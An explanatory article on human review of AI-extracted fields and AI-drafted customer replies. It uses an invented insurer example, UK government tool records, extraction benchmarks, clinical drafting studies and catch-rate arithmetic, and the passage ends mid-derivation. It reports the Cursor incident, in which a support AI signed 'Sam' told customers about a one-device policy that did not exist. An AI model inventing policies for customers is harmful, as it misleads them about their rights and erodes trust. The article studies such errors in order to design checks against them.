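# Human review of AI-extracted data and AI-drafted customer messages as a risk control

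## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop of a drafting and extraction tool?

Human review of AI output is a workplace control in which an employee checks what a software tool has extracted or written before the organisation relies on it. Insurers and government departments use it for incoming mail. A large language model (LLM), the type of system behind ChatGPT, extracts the facts from a customer's message and drafts a reply. An employee then decides whether to record the facts and whether to send the reply. This arrangement is usually called *human in the loop*. Strictly, the term means that nothing takes effect until a person approves it, but companies and researchers also use it for people who watch a system at work or who see only part of its output.

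### One message, from arrival to reply

In an invented example, an insurer's claims inbox receives 10,000 messages a month, a little under 500 each working day. One is from a policyholder whose kitchen flooded on 3 March. She gives her policy number, says a plumber charged her £640, and asks what the insurer needs from her to settle the claim.

The tool first turns the message into named data fields, a step called *extraction*. Here the fields are a policy number, a date of loss, an amount and a reply address. It uses the policy number to look up her cover in the case system, and it searches a library of approved wording for passages on water damage. The model then writes a reply based on both the retrieved text and the customer's question, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. The reply is a *draft*, meaning that nobody has sent it yet.

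The item then goes to a *handler*, the employee who checks the tool's output and is responsible for what the insurer records or sends. The handler compares each field with the original message and confirms or corrects it. The handler can then accept the draft, edit it, or reject it and write a new one. Before sending, the handler checks that the address belongs to the claimant.

These stages depend on each other, which is easy to miss on screen. If the tool gets one digit of the policy number wrong, it may retrieve another customer's cover and write a fluent reply about it. The tool has already written the draft by the time the handler sees the extracted fields, so correcting the number does not correct the reply. The handler has to discard the draft or run the tool again.

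Two measures describe how well the check works. The *catch rate* is the share of the tool's errors that the handler finds and corrects. An *escaped error* is one that passes the check and reaches the customer or the records. If the tool made 500 errors in a month and handlers corrected 400, the catch rate would be 80 per cent and 100 errors would escape. The insurer cannot calculate the catch rate from its sent mail because escaped errors look like any other text. It can estimate the rate by placing known errors, called *seeded errors*, in the review queue and removing them before sending.

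A low catch rate can come from *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or despite contrary evidence. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, argues that when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, no matter who has the final say.

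### Approving, sampling and watching

The EDPS defines human oversight broadly, as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. People can do some of this during the system's design, or in audits after it has made its decisions. The EDPS considers that oversight may matter most while the system is running, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. Oversight is "meaningful" if it improves the decisions and is more than a formality, and "effective" if it tangibly improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm.

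If the insurer requires approval of every item, all 10,000 messages wait for a handler. Under *selective review*, the insurer sends only some of them to a person, chosen by risk or by the tool's confidence. It might set a *confidence threshold*, a score above which an item can skip human review. If 7,000 messages scored above the threshold, handlers would read only the other 3,000 and catch no errors in the 7,000. Selective review also needs a working way to pass cases to a person. The EDPS warns that if designers don't explicitly provide one, a system may detect high uncertainty and carry on regardless.

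Monitoring happens after the tool's output has been used. A supervisor reads a sample of last week's replies, or goes through the logs after a complaint. If this reveals that the tool has been quoting an outdated excess, the insurer can stop further letters from going out with the error, but it cannot recall the ones customers have already read.

The vocabulary for these roles is not settled. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by what is left for the user to do. A "collaborator" can freely modify the agent's work and take over at any point, which is close to the role of the insurer's handler. An "approver" is involved only when the agent fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission, which is closer to selective review than to approval of every item. An "observer" has activity logs and an emergency off switch. A statement that a company's staff "approve"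 AI output therefore does not show how much of the output they see.

Unlike a drafting tool, a chatbot sends its words straight to the customer. The UK Government (2025), in its *Artificial Intelligence Playbook*, treats real-time human review of such systems as impossible and asks departments to maintain human control through full testing before launch, regular checks of the live tool, and a way for users to report problems and prompt a human review.

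Some companies have workers monitor a customer service chatbot and step in when needed, which is very different from approving drafts before they are sent. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report a field experiment with 647 customer service workers on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, covering 680,676 chats in August 2024. For the 302 workers in the treatment group, an AI system answered customers directly in a subset of standardised chats. The worker assigned to each chat could watch it and take over, and an algorithm flagged chats at risk of failing. The researchers also call this arrangement human-in-the-loop.

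Chats became shorter, and customers came back about the same issue about as often, but ratings of the chats eligible for AI fell substantially. Workers maintained service quality when they took over problems the system couldn't handle. They did less well, and put in less effort, when the algorithm brought them in because the customer was already frustrated. A bad draft at the invented insurer takes up some of the handler's time, whereas on Taobao the customer had often run into the failure before the worker did. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well people check drafts.

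### Designs that organisations have documented

The UK government requires its central departments to publish records of the algorithmic tools they use in decision-making. Three of these records cover correspondence, and the human check comes at different points in them.

The Department for Education's *Correspondence Drafter* describes a tool that drafts replies to emails but leaves staff to send them. A member of staff pastes the body of an incoming email into the tool, which searches briefing packs of standard lines on subjects such as school admissions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then writes a reply from the passages it retrieves. Staff can change the tone, edit the text or rewrite it entirely. When they are satisfied, they copy the reply into a new email, where they check the text again and confirm the address. For questions outside the briefing packs, the developers built in a default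 response that the information is not available.

The department receives about 1,000 external queries a month and expects the final version of the tool to handle 800. It estimates that drafting time will fall from about 30 minutes to one. That would save staff nearly 390 hours a month, but the department does not separately estimate the time they spend checking, which could become the larger part of the work. There was also little evidence on accuracy when the record appeared in December 2025. The team had compared outputs with expected answers, but the tool had not yet entered user testing. The department does name "human reliance risk", but its mitigations would not help an employee notice a wrong sentence, since they are only that the source material is public and that staff can go back to manual drafting if they cannot access the tool.

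The Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales, uses its *Correspondence Drafting Tool* to draft letters. The tool draws details from the case management system and places draft content in a template. Fixed rules choose the template where possible, and otherwise a GPT-4 model does. The model also puts complex legal language into plain words. An author then refines the letter for its context, and it goes through several layers of review and approval by trained staff.

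In August 2025 the tool had 30 users and had handled 230 requests in total. The average request produced about 86 tokens, perhaps 60 or 70 words, which suggests that the model filled in passages and the template supplied much of each letter. That leaves reviewers less generated text to check, but it moves some of the risk to the choice of template and the case data. Staff previously wrote these letters in Word, and the service acknowledges that copying information by hand could also introduce errors. It has not published how many errors each layer of approval finds, so outsiders cannot yet judge the value of the extra layers.

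The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) uses an AI tool, *Correspondence Triage*, to sort incoming email before employees write replies. Its correspondence mailbox has received an average of 30,540 messages a month since March 2024. The tool identifies the type of case, extracts names and addresses, and enters the details of some messages in a case management system. It may suggest a standard response to a repeat enquiry, such as a petition, but employees prepare, sign off and release the replies.

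The FCDO is unusual in publishing test results for individual extraction models. It reports precision, the share of extracted values that are correct, and recall, the share of values present in the text that the model finds. The model for sender names and email addresses scored 0.86 on precision and 0.66 on recall, so it missed about a third of them. The model that identifies which minister the writer is addressing scored 0.95 on precision and 0.75 on recall. The FCDO gives no detailed figures for a newer prompt that also extracts correspondents' details.

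Misses on that scale make the timing of the check important. FCDO staff can overwrite a predicted field, and people review the information before anyone answers a member of the public, but the tool can write to the case system before that review. The FCDO identifies a wrong name or email address in the case record as its key risk. Carefully checking the outgoing letter would protect the correspondent, but the record could stay wrong until somebody noticed.

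Users of Enate's commercial *Email Data Extraction* software review and correct the extracted data before they create a ticket. The software compares the subject line and body of an incoming email with the names of the ticket's fields and fills in the values that fit best. Enate lists inbound claims among the uses.

Its documentation also shows that handlers at an insurer would still have some typing to do. The software does not read attachments, so it would skip the plumber's invoice. It does not support currency fields or tables, although a plain text field can hold an amount, and varying date formats can reduce its accuracy. A handler would therefore have to enter or carefully check values such as the policyholder's £640 and her date of 3 March. Enate claims high accuracy but gives no figure.

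### How often does a person stand in the way?

Company statements are a poor guide to what human reviewers do. Fortune (2025) reported that the American insurer Allstate uses generative AI to help remove jargon from the 50,000 messages it sends customers each day. Allstate's chief information officer, Zulfi Jeevanjee, told the *Wall Street Journal* that claims agents still check the emails for accuracy but no longer write them. *Allstate Is Demanding We Delete These Quotes by Its Exec* (Tangermann) reports that a company spokesperson then gave a different account, in which employees draft and send all customer emails and may choose to use AI to make them clearer. Agents in Jeevanjee's account check text they didn't write, while those in the spokesperson's account already know what the message should say and check whether the AI has changed its meaning. The public cannot tell from the two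 statements which of these tasks Allstate's staff perform.

Software designs are less open to interpretation. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examines 6,003 public templates for n8n, a platform on which users build automations by connecting blocks on a screen. The model's main task was text generation in 31 per cent of the templates and information extraction in 18 per cent. The paper traces the connections from each model for up to six steps to see whether the model's output could reach an external action, such as sending an email, and what stood in between.

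| What lies between the model and an external action | Templates | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| A human approval step | 167 | 2.78% |
| Automated logic or validation only | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Nothing: the output can reach the action directly | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| No path to an external action found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No traceable model step | 372 | 6.20% |

Among the templates in which the model's output reached an external action, about 4 per cent had a person approve the output first. That figure may overstate human control, because Tang and colleagues counted a whole template as human-controlled if just one of its paths contained an approval step.

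However, the 2.78 per cent figure may understate human control. The researchers looked for explicit approval steps, but a person can control what gets sent without one. One template sorts incoming Gmail messages, writes replies and saves them as drafts in the original thread for somebody to send. The figure is not a rate for customer email, because "external action" also covers database entries and internal chat messages. Public templates include tutorials and demonstrations, and companies keep many of their production systems private. The study is good evidence that approval steps are rare in the designs people share and copy, but not of how often insurers or government departments use them.

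Two of the templates show what a designer has to decide. In one, an approval request goes out by Slack or email, and if nobody approves or rejects it in time, the item goes to a manager. The invented insurer needs a similar rule for a draft that no handler opens, and under the strict meaning of human in the loop, that draft must stay unsent. The other template extracts data from invoices. Code repairs badly formatted output and looks for duplicates, and only ambiguous invoices wait for a person, so this is selective review. A well-formed but wrong amount could pass all of these checks because, as Tang and colleagues point out, such automated checks do not establish whether the extracted values match the original document.

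### Fewer errors and fewer leaks

Organisations promise that human review will reduce *leakage* and the number of errors that reach customers and records. These errors include *hallucinations*, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Leakage here means personal or confidential information reaching someone who should not have it. The UK Government uses "data leakage" more narrowly, for model responses that reveal confidential information. The wider meaning is more useful at a claims desk, because a reply sent to the wrong person does the same damage whether a person or a model wrote it.

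The promises require different checks. Suppose the reply about the flooded kitchen is correct in every detail but goes to the policyholder's former husband, whose address is still on the file. A handler who compares the draft with the policy will find nothing wrong. To catch the confidentiality breach, the handler has to check who will read the message and whether that person is entitled to its contents. A letter that misquotes the excess but goes to the right person doesn't breach confidentiality, but it could cost the customer money.

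The Crown Prosecution Service relies on human accuracy and quality checks to guard against hallucination, and mainly on technical measures for security, including access permissions, penetration testing and deleting data from the tool once a letter is final. The Department for Education has less to protect in retrieval because its briefing packs contain no sensitive information, and its staff check the address by hand. At the insurer, a handler can stop a draft that discloses too much, but by then the model has already processed the policyholder's message. If the insurer uses the model through an outside provider's interface, the provider has received her data too.

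## What errors do these tools make, and which of them can a handler see?

A handler can find most of the errors these tools make only by checking the draft against other records. A misspelt word shows in the draft itself, but even a careful reader can miss a wrong amount or a missing condition without comparing the draft with the original message, the customer's account or the current policy wording. For example, a handler would find the former husband's address by opening the customer's file, and a misquoted excess by opening the policy.

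### Errors in the extracted fields

| Error | Example at the invented insurer | What the handler must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Misread character | A policy number ending 3817 becomes 3877 | The original message or scan, then the name on the account |
| Right value, wrong field | The plumber's £640 goes into the field for the excess | The original message, to see what the figure refers to |
| Missed field | The phone number stays blank although the customer gave one | The whole message, including attachments |
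| Invented value | A date of loss appears although the customer gave none | The whole message, to establish that the value is not there |
| Wrong conversion | "04/03" becomes 3 April, or €640 becomes £640 | The original, and the country it came from |

Misread characters come mostly from scans and photographs, because the text of an email is already digital. *Smart Content Ingestion for Generative AI Workloads* (2026) gives a character error rate of 0.13 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.39 per cent for Mistral OCR v3, another document reader. If the errors were spread evenly, about 1.3 per cent of ten-character policy numbers would contain at least one error with Gemini, and about 13 per cent would with Mistral. In practice the errors may not be spread evenly. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) warns that a low average can hide errors in the values that matter most, and that a stronger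 language model later in the process cannot recover text lost at the reading stage.

Business documents also repeat dates, amounts and reference numbers in the same format, so a correct value can end up in the wrong field. In *ExtractBench*, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) tested 14 systems on 370 such documents. They report that the typical failure on densely filled forms was inventing a value for a field left blank on the page. On long documents, the systems tended to drop whole entries rather than misread them. A handler is likely to notice an empty field in the extracted data, but a list of nine stolen items looks complete, and the handler will discover a missing tenth only by checking the customer's own list.

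Invented values can look normal. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues at the American insurer John Hancock trained a small open model on synthetic cheques all dated 2024. When they gave it 400 cheques in an Indian format, it returned "06/05/2024" as the date of every one. That is a valid date, so a handler would have had to look at the cheque to see that the model had invented it.

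Swapped days and months are just as hard to spot. A tool that assumes the American order turns a British "04/03" from 4 March into 3 April. The swap gives an impossible date only if the day is later than the 12th, so it can pass unnoticed on 132 dates in the year. The policyholder's 3 March is safe because "03/03" reads the same both ways.

Software can reject some errors before a handler sees them. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) gives the example of an invoice for $1,530.00 dated February 12, 2024, with an extracted date of "2024-02-31" and an extracted amount of "1530.50". A calendar rule catches the impossible date, but no format rule catches the extra 50 cents. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson and Pennington, 2026), which is unrelated to the other benchmark of that name, tested models on a financial form with 369 fields,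 and none could produce valid output. Software can detect that kind of total failure, so it is less dangerous to a customer than one wrong amount in a correctly formatted record.

Some tools mark where in the document they found each value, which should spare the handler a search, but the marks are not yet dependable. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the best system scored 85 per cent for returning a correct value with the right page, but only 46 per cent for returning a correct value with the right words on that page. General-purpose models gave no location by default.

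### How accurate is extraction?

Accuracy per field can make a tool look better than it will seem to a handler, who deals with whole records. Suppose a tool extracts 20 fields from each message and gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent, so about 18 per cent of records contain at least one error. At the invented insurer, that would be about 1,800 of the 10,000 messages a month.

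Assuming that errors are independent gives close to the highest possible share of records with an error. The tool makes 2,000 field errors a month however they are distributed. If each fell in a different record, 2,000 records, or 20 per cent, would contain an error. If the errors clustered in a few bad scans, far fewer records would.

Two of the 2026 benchmarks measure both individual fields and whole documents. The first three rows below come from Goh and Mueller, who tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Both work for Cleanlab, the company behind the error-scoring method they propose. The cheque results come from Patel and colleagues, whose field figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of returned values that are right with the share of values on the page that the system found.

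| Test | Fields per document | Field score | Documents fully correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Insurance claims | 4, each with several parts | 75–78% | 30–40% |
| Financial news and filings | 7 | 89–95% | 42–70% |
| Personal details in text | 56 possible | 97–98% | 26–46% |
| Cheques, commercial models | 4 | 86–93% | 15–45% |
| Cheques, best model trained for the task | 4 | 98.5% | 89% |

The insurance claims are the closest match to the flooded kitchen example, and they have the lowest scores in the field column. This may be partly because each of the four fields combines several values, such as the policy number, the holder's name and the period of cover. The researchers also wrote these documents themselves, and the document scores are all multiples of 1/30, which suggests a small test set.

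The same results allow a rough test of the assumption that field errors are independent. For the insurance claims, multiplying the field accuracies predicts that 32 to 36 per cent of documents would be fully correct, close to the 30 to 40 per cent observed. For the personal details, GPT-5's field accuracy of 97.9 per cent predicts 30 per cent, but 46 per cent were fully correct because errors tended to occur in the same documents.

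Errors also cluster in particular fields. On insurance application forms with 36 fields, Patel and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 got 77 per cent of the fields right, while two open models trained on similar forms got 93 per cent. Nearly all the gap came from nine tick-box fields. GPT-4.1 read the boxes correctly about half the time, whereas one small trained model read them correctly 99 per cent of the time. The trained models and GPT-4.1 were about equally accurate on typed text. A handler who knew only the overall accuracy for the form would not know to check the boxes first.

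The kind of document can matter as much as the choice of model. *UNIKIE-BENCH* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on document images. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 82 per cent, but its scores ranged from 54 per cent on commercial documents to 92 per cent on nutrition labels. Length matters too. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 88 per cent on documents of up to ten pages and 28 per cent on documents of more than 50. More than half of the 14 systems they tested scored above 90 per cent on the short documents, which is encouraging for a claims inbox. The highest score, 96.6 per cent, went to a product of the researchers' own company.

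The same company has since published a much harder test. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *ExtractBench Pro* that many systems now exceed 95 per cent on the headline measures of most existing benchmarks. They built 100 synthetic documents full of charts, private terminology and special rules, and made them harder whenever they proved too easy for the pilot systems. The most accurate system, Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 5.5, extracted 61 of the 100 without an error. These documents average 26 pages, so the result does not predict accuracy on a short email about a kitchen. But an insurer that also receives engineers' reports and loss schedules cannot assume that the latest model will extract their data correctly.

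These figures cannot replace a test on an organisation's own mail. Even a task that looks simple can go badly there, as the Foreign Office found with senders' names and email addresses.

### A wrong date becomes a refusal

Suppose the policyholder's message also says that the plumber traced the leak to a dishwasher installed on 12 January. Her cover began on 1 February, so the policy was in force when the kitchen flooded on 3 March. However, the tool enters 12 January as the date of loss.

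Patel and colleagues tested commercial systems on cheques, and every system did worst on the date field, mainly because most of them returned any text on the page that looked like a date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 686 wrong dates and 304 right ones. Five changes to GPT-4.1's instructions and settings, including an explicit date format and worked examples, raised its date accuracy only from about 79 to 81 per cent.

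The tool then does everything else correctly. It finds the right policy, compares 12 January with the start of cover, and retrieves the approved wording for losses that happened before a policy began. It writes that the insurer is sorry to hear about the damage but cannot pay the plumber's £640 bill, because the damage occurred on 12 January and cover started on 1 February. The name and amount are right, the tone is considerate, and the conclusion follows from the dates.

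A handler who reads only the draft will find nothing wrong with it. Opening the account confirms that cover began on 1 February. The draft and the extracted field both give 12 January, but this doesn't show that the date is right, because the model took it from the field. The handler can find the error only by checking the customer's message. Searching the message for "12 January" is not enough, because the date does appear there, and the handler has to read the whole sentence to see that it refers to the dishwasher.

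If the refusal goes out, the wrong date also stays in the claim record. A colleague who handles her complaint using only the record will see that the date and the refusal agree.

### Errors in the draft

A draft can be wrong even when every extracted field is right. The model may invent a policy or a promise, for example that the insurer pays all water damage claims within five working days. To catch this, the handler has to look for the commitment in the current rules or ask somebody with the authority to make it. This is harder than checking a quotation, because a handler who cannot find the five-day rule may conclude either that it does not exist or that they have looked in the wrong place.

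In April 2025, the support system for Cursor, an AI-assisted code editor, was emailing customers replies that no person had approved. Some users were being logged out when they switched computers. One who asked about it received an email signed "Sam", which attributed the problem to a new policy limiting each subscription to one device. "Sam" was an AI system, and Cursor had no such policy. The reply spread online, and some users announced that they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder, then publicly corrected the answer and apologised.

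The false policy was a plausible explanation of a real fault, so careful proofreading would not have exposed it. An employee who knew the subscription terms, or looked for the new policy before approving the email, could have stopped the email. The incident cannot show how often employees would catch such an error.

A draft can match its source and be wrong because the source is outdated. If the insurer's library still contains last year's wording, with an excess of £250, the model will quote £250, and a handler who checks the draft against the retrieved passage will find that they match. The handler has to check which version applied to the policy on the date of loss, which may be the older one if the claim arrives late.

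When a draft omits a condition, the remaining sentence is true but incomplete. For example, the insurer may cover water damage to the kitchen but not the repair of the appliance that leaked. A draft that mentions only the covered damage would lead the policyholder to expect all of her £640. The handler must read the complete clause, because the retrieved extract may also omit the exception.

To notice that a draft leaves a question unanswered, the handler needs to see the customer's message. If a policyholder asks what she has to send in, for example, a polite reply about how the insurer assesses water damage could be entirely correct without answering her question.

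Tone is the easiest of these to judge from the draft, but the handler sometimes also needs to know who the customer is and why they wrote. For example, a cheerful opening that suits a reply about a change of address is painful in a reply to a widow.

### Evidence from doctors' inboxes

The most detailed studies of AI-drafted replies come from medicine, where patients write to their doctors through online portals. For *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) collected 146,000 conversations at Dartmouth Health, a largely rural American hospital system. The conversations involved 10,105 patients and took place between January 2020 and September 2024. Each consisted of a patient's message and a clinician's reply.

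The test sets were much smaller than the full collection. The researchers used 144,000 of the conversations for training and drew their test material from the rest. One test set had 300 real messages with ideal replies written by paid clinicians, another had 300 real messages with the replies clinicians had sent at the time, and the third had 100 partly synthetic messages that the researchers could share publicly. The researchers generated the AI drafts themselves, and the hospital did not allow the models to answer live messages.

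The researchers tested three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers (Llama 3, Aloe and Qwen3) and three larger ones (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS). To protect patients' privacy, they ran the larger models only on the 100 synthetic messages.

To estimate the editing burden, another model compared each draft with the clinician's reply and counted how much content matched, how much the clinician would have to add and how much they would have to delete. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a list of suitable themes in its instructions, did best among the larger models. On average, only 20 per cent of its draft matched the clinician's reply, and the draft covered 43 per cent of what the clinician had written. The researchers combine the two measures into a score of 0.26, which they interpret as a 26 per cent reduction in editing.

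That score looks less poor when clinicians are compared with each other. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the score was 0.24. Much of the editing burden therefore comes from differences in judgement and style, and the score is not an error rate.

Models without special adaptation tended to answer when a clinician would first have asked for more information. They asked about symptoms in 2 per cent of their drafts, compared with 36 per cent of clinicians' replies, and offered a medical assessment in 89 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for clinicians. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took an acid reflux drug and complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

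The university's headline goes beyond the study, which did not measure time. Tim Burdick, a physician and co-author, estimates that editing 75 per cent of a draft may take more time and energy than writing from scratch. He guesses that doctors would benefit substantially only if they had to edit less than 30 per cent.

An earlier study, *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025), examined the faults in 201 drafts from a pilot at an academic medical centre in Ohio. It separated the 139 drafts that answered general messages from the 62 that answered clerical ones, which were requests for paperwork, letters, medications and test results. The tool ran on GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, so the fault rates are out of date, but the types of fault are still informative.

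Two physicians found a problem with the information in 53 per cent of clerical drafts, compared with 40 per cent of general drafts. The most common problem was that the draft did not address what the patient wanted to know, which at least one physician marked in 39 per cent of clerical drafts and 24 per cent of general ones. For example, one patient asked about donating a kidney and the draft gave information about donating blood. Mistakes about how the clinic worked appeared in 18 per cent of clerical drafts and 15 per cent of general ones. Incorrect information appeared in 16 per cent of clerical drafts and 8 per cent of general ones.

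The physicians would have used part of the draft for 45 per cent of the clerical messages and 57 per cent of the general ones. They judged that about a third of these usable clerical drafts and 45 per cent of the usable general ones needed major edits. The two physicians differed widely on the general drafts, with one estimating that 26 per cent needed major edits and the other 65 per cent.

These counts probably miss some errors. The physicians saw no more of the patient's record than the model did, and they assumed the information it used was accurate. A draft based on an out-of-date medication list would have looked fine to them. The team also chose the messages for variety, so the percentages do not represent an ordinary day's messages.

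### From the clinic to the claims desk

Neither the clinical judgement nor the percentages carry over to business mail. An insurer can supply approved wording for most replies, and its handlers probably disagree less about what to write than doctors do about treatment. But the clerical results suggest that routine mail is not necessarily safe for a drafting tool. A model has no basis for stating whether a form has arrived, or which department issues a letter, unless it has the customer's record and information about how the office works.

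Answering too soon also matters at a claims desk. If the policyholder had not given the date of the flood, the right reply would be to ask for it. A draft that explained the cover based on an assumed date would look more helpful, and the handler would notice the missing question only by checking what the insurer still needed to know.

*Joining forces for online feedback management* (Katsiuba, Dolata and Schwabe, 2025) examines a Swiss company that prepares replies to online reviews of hotels and restaurants. Between August 2023 and July 2024, managers at those businesses revised 61 per cent of 2,560 AI-generated replies before publication, but only 15 per cent of 15,098 written by people. The comparison favours the human writers because they were professionals and their replies normally had an extra check before reaching the manager. Managers may also have revised some replies to suit their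 taste rather than to correct errors.

An earlier version of the company's tool often gave the wrong name or location for the business. These errors were usually in the body of the reply, and the greeting and closing were almost always correct. One professional writer called such a reply a burden because it "looks good and correct, but it is not". The writer could find the mistake only by checking the name against the company's information about the hotel or restaurant.

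## How much error should a check remove, and which items need one?

The number of errors that reach customers depends on the tool's error rate, the catch rate, and how often handlers introduce errors by changing something that was right. An organisation that knows these three rates can calculate how many errors will escape. If it also knows what an error and a check each cost, it can work out which items are worth checking.

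### Counting the errors that escape

Let e be the share of items the tool gets wrong, q the catch rate, and f the share of correct items that handlers spoil. A fraction e of all items arrives wrong, and handlers miss a fraction 1 − q of those. The other 1 − e arrive correct, and handlers spoil a fraction f of them. Adding the two gives:

escaped error rate = e(1 − q) + (1 − e)f

Suppose first that handlers never spoil anything, so f is zero. The invented insurer's tool gets 4 per cent of 10,000 messages wrong, which is 400 errors a month. Handlers catch and correct 80 per cent of these, or 320, and 80 escape. The insurer then buys a tool that gets only 1 per cent wrong, which is 100 errors a month. If handlers now catch just 40 per cent of them, 60 escape. That is only a quarter fewer than before, even though the new tool makes three quarters fewer errors.

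Only 20 errors would have got past review if reviewers had still caught 80 per cent of them, but 80 would have if reviewers had caught only 20 per cent, and customers would then have gained nothing from the new tool. These catch rates are assumptions, and a real insurer would have to measure its own.

The formula also gives the catch rate needed to keep escaped errors to a share t of all items, which is at least 1 − t/e for handlers who introduce no errors of their own. If the insurer can tolerate 20 escaped errors a month, or 0.2 per cent of items, its handlers must catch 95 per cent of the old tool's errors but only 80 per cent of the new tool's.

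Organisations easily overlook f. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes recording four outcomes of a review: the reviewer corrects an error, accepts an error, changes a correct output unnecessarily, or passes an ambiguous case to someone else. If a handler reads "04/03" the American way and changes a correct 4 March to 3 April, that counts towards f. Rewording a sentence to taste does not, if the new sentence is also true.

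Even a small f matters when the tool is accurate. If handlers spoil 0.5 per cent of correct items, they add about 50 errors to the 60 they miss from the new tool. Customers then receive about 110 errors, compared with 100 if there were no check. A check reduces errors only if eq is greater than (1 − e)f. For the new tool and a 40 per cent catch rate, handlers must spoil fewer than about one correct item in 250.

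### Ability, caution and rare errors

The catch rate can fall after the tool improves even if handlers have not become careless. Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a checker can tell correct items from incorrect ones and how readily they object.

In the standard model, each item gives the handler some level of suspicion. Wrong items tend to arouse more suspicion than correct ones, but the bell curves showing suspicion for the two groups overlap. The distance between the curves' centres, measured in standard deviations, is the handler's ability to tell wrong items from correct ones, written d′ ("dee-prime"). The handler objects when suspicion passes a level called the *criterion*. Lowering the criterion catches more errors but also produces more false alarms, which are objections to correct items. A handler who rejected every draft would catch every error, which is why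 *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends recording false alarms as well as misses.

A false alarm can lead the handler to spoil a correct item, but usually the handler looks something up, finds that the tool was right and moves on after losing a few minutes. That lost time should still affect where the handler sets the criterion.

In this model, a handler with a d′ of 2 who catches 80 per cent of errors also objects to about 12 per cent of correct items. With the old tool, the handler raises 320 justified objections and about 1,180 false alarms a month, so roughly one objection in five is right. With the new tool and the same criterion, the handler raises 80 justified objections and about 1,220 false alarms a month, so one in 16 is right.

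A handler weighing wasted time against missed errors would now object less readily. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses the standard result that the best criterion depends on how common errors are and how good or bad each outcome is. If only the error rate changes, the best criterion rises by the logarithm of the factor by which the odds that an item is correct increase, divided by d′. Those odds have gone from 24 to 1 to 99 to 1, so the criterion rises by about 0.7 standard deviations. False alarms drop to 3 per cent of correct items and the catch rate drops to 55 per cent. About 45 errors escape instead of 20, although the handler is as able as before and is choosing reasonably. With a d′ of 1.3, the same change in the odds would lower the catch rate from 80 per cent to 40.

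Ability also depends on what the handler consults. A handler who reads only the draft has a d′ of zero for the refusal letter with the dishwasher's date in it. Opening the customer's message would raise d′, while telling the handler to be more careful would only produce more false alarms.

The model is a simplification. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) applies it to people who review online posts, and warns that the model's estimates go wrong when the signals form three clusters rather than two. A claims inbox that mixes obvious errors with invisible ones could have the same problem, so an insurer learns more from a separate catch rate for each kind of error than from one overall rate.

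### When a second reviewer helps

If two handlers check every item and each catches 80 per cent of errors independently, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. Of the old tool's 400 errors, 16 would escape instead of 80. This assumes the errors the first handler missed are no harder to find than the rest.

Suppose instead that 60 of the 400 errors are wrong dates like the dishwasher's, and that both handlers compare the draft only with the extracted fields, which contain the same wrong date. Neither handler can catch any of the 60. The first catches 320 of the other 340 errors and misses 20. The second, who is just as good, catches 19 of those 20, so 61 errors escape. The second handler would have caught 80 per cent of the original 400 errors, but catches only 24 per cent of the 80 that the first handler missed. The insurer has paid for 10,000 extra checks to remove 19 errors. If the second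 handler had worked from the customers' messages and caught 80 per cent of what the first had missed, only 16 errors would have escaped.

Software has the same weakness. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, a study from the Singapore bank OCBC, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two models read invoices and advertising order forms five times each. Agreement among the five readings scored between 0.54 and 0.73 at separating correct values from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores were low because a model often returned the same wrong value every time.

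Having a model read a document in two different ways works better than repeating one reading. In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) had GPT-4o read invoices twice. The first reading asked for each field in turn, which tends to produce invented values. The second asked for whatever stood out on the page, which tends to miss inconspicuous values. Adding the second reading to a system that already used many other signals cut the paper's measure of routing risk by 34 per cent. Repeating the first reading five times did only about 5 per cent better on that measure than using the model's word probabilities. The test covered 267 fields, so the size of these gains is uncertain.

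An organisation might also consider a second AI model as the extra reviewer. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked answers to questions about medical images. The odds that a model's verdict was wrong were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong, and most mistakes were accepting wrong answers. An insurer that tried this would need to count the wrong drafts its AI reviewer approved, because a high overall score could come almost entirely from correct drafts.

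### Choosing which items to check

A check costs the same whether or not the item turns out to be wrong, so the insurer has to decide in advance which items justify it. Let p be the probability that a particular item is wrong, L the loss if the error escapes, and c the cost of checking. Without a check, the expected loss is pL. With one, it is p(1 − q)L + c, because some errors still get through and the insurer has paid for the handler's time. The check is worthwhile when the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

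pqL > c

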